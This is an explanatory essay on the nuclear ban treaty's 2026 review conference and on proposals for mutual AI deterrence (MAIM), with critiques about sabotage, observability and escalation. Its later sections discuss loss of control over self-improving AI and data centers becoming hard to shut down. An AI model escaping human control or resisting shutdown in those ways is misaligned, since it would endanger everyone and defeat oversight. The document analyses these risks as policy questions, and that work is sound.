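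VCDNP's *Security Risks Emanating from Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an account by a Vienna research center, describes consultations that tried to connect humanitarian arguments with security arguments. The results were presented to the parties in March 2025. The consultations compared the uncertain assumptions behind deterrence with evidence that the effects of nuclear war would cross borders. From this, the parties argue that nuclear deterrence can endanger countries that have no say in it, so those countries have a security interest in ending it.

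A rough calculation shows when they would be right. Let c be the yearly chance of a great-power war that deterrence prevents, W what a country would lose in that war, and N what it would lose in a nuclear one. Deterrence makes the country safer only if the yearly risk of nuclear war, p, satisfies

p × N < c × W, or p < c × W / N.

Suppose c is 2%. A distant neutral country might lose 1 unit from disrupted trade in a conventional war and 50 in a nuclear famine, so deterrence is worthwhile for it only if p is below 0.04%. An ally on the front line might lose 30 units in a conventional invasion and 100 in a nuclear war, so its limit is 0.6%. If p is actually 0.1%, it is in the neutral country's interest to oppose deterrence and in the ally's interest to support it.

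These numbers are invented, and they leave out the risk of rearmament. But the parties do not have to prove that deterrence will fail soon, because even a small risk may be too much for a country that gains little from deterrence.

### The first review conference

The parties met in New York from November 30 to December 4, 2026, with Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa presiding. His country built six nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) reports his view that the idea that states can keep nuclear weapons forever and never use them "defies credibility".

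The treaty now has 75 parties, and another 26 countries have signed but not ratified it. The president of the General Assembly called this a majority of the world's countries, but the 26 signatories do not yet have to carry out its terms. Growth has also slowed, as the treaty already had 74 parties in September 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance*.

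On the last day, the parties adopted a declaration that rejected "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies". They also called nuclear weapons "an acute and fundamental threat to the security of every state", according to Jiji Press' *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026).

The parties adopted the declaration by consensus, along with nine decisions. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that one decision was to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but that the parties put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. They can help people the weapons have already harmed without any nuclear-armed state's agreement, so the lack of funding is a more telling failure than the lack of disarmament.

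"Fallacy" is too strong a word, because fear of nuclear war has plainly restrained leaders in some crises. The declaration's claim that deterrence creates unacceptable risks is easier to defend, because countries that never accepted those risks can fairly call them unacceptable.

### Humanity, or every state?

Some scholars call the ban "counter-securitization" because its supporters present nuclear weapons, which governments describe as protection, as the real threat. In the preamble, the negotiators wrote that nuclear risks "concern the security of all humanity" and have "grave implications for human survival". This makes humanity, rather than any one state, the referent object, or the thing in danger.

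The TPNW's operative articles are less dramatic, relying on national laws, inspections, meetings and aid. Securitization is meant to justify extraordinary measures, and the scientists of 1946 wanted an international body to own the world's uranium. The TPNW's parties, by contrast, did not ask for the power to enforce disarmament, and they have none. The treaty works mainly by denying that nuclear weapons are a legitimate source of security.

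So the treaty does both, but it is supposed to work mainly by removing the bomb's status. The parties have also increasingly argued in terms of states. By 2026, they were warning about the security of "every state", which may persuade a defense ministry more easily than an appeal to the species. This argument also avoids the question of who speaks for humanity, since each government can speak for its own people. But the governments that accept it mostly have no nuclear weapons to give up. Sears thought the great powers decided whether a danger to humanity led to action, and the parties have not persuaded any of them.

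### What the nuclear states and their allies object to

On the day of the 2017 vote, the United States, Britain and France said they did not intend ever to join the treaty. They called it "incompatible with the policy of nuclear deterrence", which they credited with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for over 70 years. They also rejected any claim that the treaty contributed to customary law, which protected the position they had defended before the Court.

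Critics complain that the treaty has no real verification system. The negotiators left most of the details to an authority that did not yet exist, and Malaysia and the Philippines were still due to lead work on creating one after the 2025 meeting, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *TPNW 3MSP Overview and Reflections*. Countries without nuclear weapons must keep the inspections they already accept, but they need not adopt the strictest kind if they have not already done so. Supporters can answer that nuclear-armed states would face a tougher standard, including assurance that they had no undeclared nuclear material, and that it makes sense to work out the details with a government that is ready to disarm. This is a reasonable defense of a first step, but no nuclear-armed state could safely disarm under the treaty as it stands. The objection is a much weaker reason for Japan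 or Norway to stay out, since neither has nuclear weapons to dismantle.

The ban may also put more pressure on democracies than on autocracies. Dutch campaigners and members of parliament pushed their government into the 2017 talks, and nobody could have done the same in Moscow, Beijing or Pyongyang. If only Western voters come to count the deaths of outsiders, their governments could lose leverage to rivals who do not, just as A lost leverage in the earlier bargain over the province. The treaty's supporters reply that its rules are the same for everyone and that its parties, which include Russia's military ally Kazakhstan, can press Russia and China directly. In June 2022, four months after the invasion of Ukraine, the parties condemned "any and all nuclear threats" but did not name Russia, which gives the critics some support.

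The allies' objection about extended deterrence is the hardest to answer. A country that believes American nuclear weapons keep Russia or North Korea from attacking would have to give up that protection while the threat remained. It might then build its own bomb. Sweden voted for the treaty in 2017, decided in 2019 not to sign it, and joined NATO in 2024.

Supporters point out that the treaty does not ban military alliances. The Philippines is both a party and an American ally, though it has never relied as openly on nuclear protection as Japan or Poland. Supporters also argue that allies are not safe if deterrence fails. According to IPPNW (2026), Kati Juva, a Finnish neurologist, told the review conference that a nuclear war using a fraction of today's weapons would leave more than 95% of Finns without adequate nutrition within two years. Finland joined NATO in 2023 because its government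 thought a Russian attack was the more pressing danger. Both fears are reasonable, but the treaty addresses only the danger of nuclear war.

### Has the ban changed anything?

Public opinion often favors the treaty. In a 2019 survey by the political scientists Stephen Herzog, Jonathon Baron and Rebecca Davis Gibbons, about 65% of Americans supported joining it. Support fell when people read arguments against the treaty, so much of that support was probably not firm. The survey cannot show that the treaty changed anyone's mind, because many people already disliked nuclear weapons.

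Some investors have pulled out of companies that make nuclear weapons. ABP, the pension fund for Dutch public employees, decided in January 2018 to sell its holdings in them, saying that attitudes had changed, including internationally. But these companies sell mainly to governments, which can keep paying them whatever a pension fund does. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for its work on the treaty, estimated that the nine nuclear-armed states spent more than $100 billion on their arsenals in 2024.

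Allied governments briefly showed more interest. Germany and Norway observed the parties' meetings in 2022 and 2023 but stayed away in 2025. Evans (2026) reports in *Deputy Speaker must take Australia to nuclear weapon ban treaty review* that ICAN's Australian branch urged the deputy speaker of Australia's House of Representatives to arrive at the 2026 conference "ready to join". Australia's governing Labor Party has been conditionally committed to joining since 2018, but the country was still outside the treaty when the conference opened.

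The Arms Control Association shares many of the treaty's aims. In its *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), Libby Flatoff told the delegates that the treaty had reinforced norms against nuclear threats, use and testing, but "has not put adequate pressure on the nuclear weapon states". She asked its parties to press Washington, Moscow and Beijing for serious talks and for the same freeze that her colleague Daryl Kimball wanted after Shenzhen. A nuclear-armed government could agree to both without giving up deterrence.

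## Do proposals for AI deterrence repeat the nuclear pattern?

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that governments deter one another from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang was running Scale AI, which supplies training data, at the time. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, predicted that states would sabotage a rival's AI project before it could give the rival lasting dominance. It called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and compared it to mutual assured destruction.

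Like nuclear deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) turns a danger to everyone into a means of pressure between great powers. But it would threaten data centers before it threatened cities, and it is meant to slow the AI race, whereas nuclear deterrence did not slow the arms race. Its main weakness is that it relies on states striking first, based on evidence that may be wrong.

### Why would a rival's lead threaten survival?

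*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, defines an "intelligence recursion" as fully autonomous AI research and development. It argues that a country that began a few months ahead might soon be far ahead, because each generation of AI systems would design the next at machine speed. That country could then invent weapons, including better drones, cyberweapons and missile defenses, faster than anyone could copy them. If those weapons could destroy or block a rival's nuclear forces, the rival would lose its second-strike capability, and MAD would end.

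A government in second place could not rely on promises that the winner would be peaceful, and it would also be in danger if the winner lost control of its own AI. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes the original paper's warning that "If the rival state loses control, survival is threatened", and that the same is true if the rival keeps control of a powerful AI. The original paper compares a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

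Even a superintelligence might find nuclear deterrence hard to defeat. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney points out that a government can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks. An attempt to block missile launchers with tiny drones would probably miss some, leaving perhaps dozens of warheads for retaliation. But MAIM only requires a government to fear domination. Delaney estimates a chance of about 70% that China would come to expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to cost it nearly all its power. The estimate is not higher partly because many influential people in China do not think today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

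### From espionage to missile strikes

Under MAIM, a government would first spy on its rival's AI projects. If it saw a bid for dominance, it could climb a ladder of increasingly serious attacks:

- covert sabotage, such as tampering with a model during training
- open cyberattacks on data centers
- physical attacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them
- attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI.

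Starting low gives the rival a chance to back down, and it lets the attacker find out whether a small attack is enough.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think some version of this will happen whether or not anyone plans it, so they propose ways to make it safer. Governments would explain in advance which activities would provoke which responses and keep discussing where the limits lie. They would build data centers far from cities, so a strike would kill few people, and would avoid protecting them in ways that look like preparation for a breakout. Inspections, and later AI tools for checking what a data center is doing, would help distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service.

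Deterrence is one of three parts of the plan. The second is nonproliferation, or keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other hostile groups. The third is competitiveness, or keeping one's own country from falling behind. This combination resembles the nuclear order after 1970, in which the leading states tried to keep the bomb from others while holding on to their own. Competitiveness is in tension with deterrence, because a country has to develop AI fast enough to keep up with its rival but not so fast that the rival attacks.

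### What changes when machines are the hostages?

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat would destroy | Cities and the people in them | AI projects first, other targets if the conflict grows |
| When a state acts | After a nuclear attack | Before a rival finishes its project |
| What triggers the response | An explosion or a warning of missiles | A judgment about research in another country |
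| What has to survive | Enough weapons to retaliate | The means of sabotage, but not the rival's project |
| Possible cost of a mistake | A nuclear war | A wrecked data center, or a war between nuclear powers |

MAIM compares most favorably with MAD in the first row. A government that sabotaged a training run might kill no one, so most of the moral objections to nuclear deterrence would apply only to the higher steps of the ladder.

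The second row matters most for stability. Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, says that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD, because MAD rested on neither side being able to strike first successfully, while MAIM would make first strikes a standing policy. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two differ, calling the parallel with MAD a teaching aid and comparing MAIM instead to American attacks on Iran's nuclear program. This is a fair reply to critics who fault MAIM for lacking a reliable means of retaliation, but it also means that the long nuclear peace is not evidence that MAIM would work. The comparison with Iran is also limited, because China could answer an American attack with nuclear weapons and Iran could not.

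*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains the difference with a formula. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of preparing it. Striking first makes sense only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π) × D) / π.

If I is 10 and D is 1,000, a strike with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 122. If the chance is 10%, the prize must exceed 9,100. A second-strike capability keeps π, the chance of success, low, so hardly any prize is big enough to justify a strike, and a country that waits is fairly safe.

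Waiting gives no such protection in a race for superintelligence. The follower may be unable to retaliate if the leader keeps control of its AI, and if the leader loses control, the follower suffers the same catastrophe despite having held back. MAIM is meant to impose the missing penalty before the race is over.

### Can anyone see the red line?

A government knows when a nuclear weapon has exploded on its territory. It may not know when a foreign laboratory has handed its research over to AI. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an article by Jason Ross Arnold, gives four reasons to expect mistakes:

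- Chips and data centers are easy to count but are an incomplete guide to progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed much less hardware than its American rivals.
- A breakthrough might come faster than spies could report it and leaders could respond.
- Many laboratories, some with several sites, are working on advanced AI, so there is a lot to watch.
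- The spying that shows how far a rival has got can also be used to steal its work, and the rival will try to hide or misrepresent its progress.

Arnold imagines American officials ordering sabotage because China is stockpiling advanced chips, when the chips are really for a national cloud computing service. Suppose an intelligence agency watches 200 large computing projects, one of which is a real attempt to build superintelligence. If the agency has a 90% chance of recognizing the real attempt and a 5% chance of mistaking each of the other projects for one, it should expect about ten false alarms, and only about one alarm in 12 would be correct.

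The government might attack anyway. If it would lose 1,000 by being dominated and an average of 50 through retaliation and escalation after an attack, it should attack whenever it thinks a breakout is more than 5% likely. A one-in-12 chance, or about 8%, is above that threshold. Its rival can make the same calculation, so each may want to strike first, like Schelling's homeowner and burglar. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, warned in a 2025 commentary of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

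David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the red line is in the wrong place, because waiting to react until AI research is fully automated leaves almost no margin for error. Laboratories also approach that point gradually, as each new model does a little more of the work, so there may never be a day when a rival can say they have crossed the line. A model trained to write better software will usually be better at AI research too, even if its developers didn't intend it.

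Abecassis also argues that the plan is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade a rival to accept inspections, but without inspections nobody can tell when to carry out the threat. To avoid this problem, a government might have to threaten things it can already see, including ordinary data centers or targets unrelated to AI, which would look much more like blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, by most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to respond. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. If talks fail to make the limits clear, they argue, a small early attack can do so.

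They are right that a vague threat can deter. But everyone would know if the American grid went down, and the only uncertainty would be how the government would respond. With AI research, it would also be uncertain whether the triggering event had happened. Using early attacks as messages also conflicts with their claim that sabotage can deter even if the victim cannot tell who did it. An anonymous attack may stop a project, but a developer whose training run fails might blame a software fault or the wrong country. To work as a warning, the attack must reveal who carried it out, which makes it easier to retaliate against.

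### Would sabotage be enough?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also argued that a state threatened with sabotage under MAIM loses its AI project whether it gives in or defies the threat and the sabotage works. It may therefore have little reason to stop before it is forced to.

Let W be what a state would gain from superintelligence, I what the project costs, and s the chance that sabotage ends it. The state should go ahead if

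(1 − s) × W > I.

If a project's payoff would be worth 100 times its cost, sabotage has to succeed more than 99% of the time to make the project a bad bet.

Abecassis doubts that sabotage would work nearly as well. Developers can restore a copy of the model saved before the attack. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably hit only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both continued at a slower pace. The RAND group was just as skeptical about force. Mazarr writes that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

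A government could make up for unreliable sabotage by threatening wider harm. If being caught also brought a punishment as large as the prize, the project would lose more than it gained on average once the chance of successful sabotage and punishment passed about 50%. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment, as opposed to deterrence by denial, which works by making an action likely to fail. Abecassis thinks the size of the prize would push MAIM from denial toward punishment, which is more likely to escalate. The attacks at the top of Delaney's list, which he considers the least likely, include nuclear explosions high above the United States to destroy electronics across the continent. Such an attack would threaten people as well as machines.

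Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined rival. It would make racing more expensive by forcing the rival to spend money on protection, and it could steer the rival away from the most dangerous methods. Data centers are also hard to hide or bury because of their size and heat, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. These are good reasons to expect delay, but the original paper made a stronger claim, describing a world where "no power dares attempt an outright grab for strategic monopoly". If a rival ignored every warning, Hendrycks and Khoja say that other states could consider "sober next steps". That phrase leaves open the hardest decision, which is what to do once sabotage has failed and the remaining options include war.

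More broadly, they argue that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. A frightened government might attack a rival's data centers even if nobody had ever written about MAIM. This is a good answer to anyone who assumes the race would go smoothly without MAIM. But it does not settle whether governments should prepare for such attacks and announce them in advance, which could make the attacks seem more normal.

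Delaney separates the prediction that MAIM will happen from the recommendation that people should help it happen. He had been a critic of the idea, as co-author with Peter Wildeford of *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. By December 2025, he gave the prediction about a one in four chance, by multiplying three guesses:

- 70% that China would expect an American superintelligence to strip it of power
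- 60% that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through attacks
- 60% that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war.

He notes that the last two depend on each other, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back hard. His figures also imply a substantial risk of the worst outcome. If the first two guesses are right, there is a 42% chance that China attacks, and in two-fifths of those cases the United States does not back down.

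### Should governments protect data centers or expose them?

Under MAIM, data centers would remain open to attack, as cities did under the ABM Treaty, so that each side has something to lose. Some of its critics at RAND would instead make data centers harder to attack, more like missiles in submarines.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the American AI industry resilient enough to keep going through an attack. Under Mazarr's similar proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch foreign progress closely, keep investing to avoid falling behind, and spread out and protect its data centers. The largest part of his plan would make society as a whole less vulnerable through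 better cybersecurity, safer infrastructure and disaster preparation.

Mazarr's case depends on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no country faces a single moment of defeat. If he is right, a government that followed MAIM might start a war over an advantage that would never have been decisive. But if AI starts improving itself quickly, protected data centers would leave other countries with no good way to stop it. Protection would also make the data centers harder to shut down from outside if the developers were losing control, which is the danger that matters most for everyone else.

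Better protection for AI projects could make MAIM more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if these projects become very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes will be left. A government that wanted to stop a rival would then have no milder options to try first.

Abecassis would move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Factories and large buildings are easier to watch than the work done inside them, and an early limit leaves time to argue before anyone attacks. But the world would have to put off some of the benefits of advanced AI.

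The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal that builds on MAIM, would create an international organization to concentrate most of the world's advanced computing power at a few monitored sites and supervise AI development there. The organization could cut off a member that broke the rules. A minority of members, perhaps 30%, could vote to switch off computers at a dangerous project, and governments able to bomb a site could still do so as a last resort. The organization's early decision-making is modeled on the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel of six countries under joint management in the 1950s.

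The plan resembles the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 and would face the same bargaining problem, because the leading country would have to give up its lead before it could be sure the system worked.

Computing power is also harder to control than uranium. Better methods could make the same hardware about ten times as effective every year, according to the proposal's own estimate. At that rate, a system that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 1,000 in two years, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller projects. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb did not shrink nearly as fast.

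### A threat to the nation or to humanity?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued openly in national terms in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series, writing that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". Gideon Futerman criticized the essays using Sears's theory, in which claims about the nation's survival displace claims about humanity's. He counted 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity". He argued that such writing helps create the race it describes, because once supremacy seems necessary for survival, a pause or a joint international project looks like surrender.

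Leicht sees the same danger in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, pointing out that leaders of the major AI developers often predict that national security officials will soon take over decisions about the technology. But the national framing is not the only one. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* analyzes 25 public statements from government agencies, technical organizations and the media, and finds talk of enemies and emergency measures as well as of risks that ordinary regulation can handle. It also finds a tension between treating AI as a national threat and as a threat to humanity.

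In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang take loss of control seriously, but they explain what governments will do about it mostly in terms of rivalry. In lines that Mazarr quotes, they call a rival with a vastly more powerful AI "a severe national security emergency" and predict that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". They say that survival is threatened whether the rival keeps control of its AI or loses it, but survival means something very different in each case. Arnold notes that officials can call a threat "existential" when they mean that their country would lose its power, which is bad but "not quite as bad as species death". A government could therefore use the possibility of human extinction to justify an attack whose real purpose was to protect its position.

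Yet MAIM, unlike Aschenbrenner's program, is an argument to American readers that their own country should not try to win outright, and that other governments would have understandable reasons to stop it if it did. *Against racing to AGI* presents MAIM as an alternative to racing, because mutual deterrence would slow both sides. Hendrycks and Khoja describe it as a stopgap for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify. Nuclear deterrence has lasted much longer than that, and Rendall has suggested that AI might become entrenched in the same way.

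The best argument for MAIM is that it does not require leaders to care about humanity. Suppose a rival is racing toward superintelligence with a 10% chance of losing control, which would cost your country 1,000, and that being dominated would cost it 300. If you join the race, the total chance that someone loses control rises to 12%, but you have an even chance of being the one who dominates. Your expected losses are

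- waiting: 10% × 1,000 + 90% × 300 = 370
- racing: 12% × 1,000 + 88% × 50% × 300 = 252.

Racing looks better, although it makes a catastrophe more likely for everyone. About one in 24 people is American. An American government that gave foreigners' lives equal weight would put the loss from a catastrophe at 24,000 instead of 1,000, so the extra two percentage points of risk would add 480 to the expected loss instead of 20. That is more than the 138 it would gain by avoiding domination, so it would wait. MAIM is meant to make a selfish government wait too, by threatening to take away what it would gain from racing.

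That works only while the danger to humanity also threatens some country's relative position. Suppose the American and Chinese governments both automate their AI research, stay level with each other, and each run an independent 10% risk of losing control. The chance that at least one of them loses control is 19%. But a government that worries only about its rival's dominance has no reason to intervene, especially if it would have to stop its own project too. A red line against all automated AI research, applied to both countries, would cover this case. But the competitiveness part of the plan gives each government a reason to allow its own automated research while forbidding its rival's.

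Even a government that put humanity first would have to ask whether MAIM would endanger more lives than it protected. Suppose MAIM slowed AI development enough to cut the chance of a loss of control that killed all 8 billion people from 10% to 6%, but added a 3% chance of a nuclear war that killed 5 billion. On average, it would save 320 million lives and lose 150 million. If it cut the first risk only to 9%, it would save 80 million and still lose 150 million. Delaney thinks reasonable people can disagree greatly about such estimates, and about how much they would mind sharing the future with China. Most of the people at risk live in neither the United States nor China and would have no say in when an attack began.

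### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have begun to talk about AI, though in much vaguer terms than these plans use. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel would be useful under either MAIM or Mazarr's plan. A government that had just bought an alarming number of chips could explain why, and one whose data center had failed could ask whether the other was responsible, though neither government might believe what the other told it.

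Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, at the meetings that also produced the nuclear declaration. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but did not describe them. The Chinese account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released afterward.

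"Always under human control" is closer to the atomic scientists' language than to MAIM's, because it describes a danger that both countries share and names no enemy. But keeping people involved in military decisions would not prevent the loss of control that Hendrycks and his critics fear. An army could require an officer to approve every strike while a laboratory in the same country let AI systems design their own successors. The September and November announcements included no limits on such research and no inspections that could detect it.
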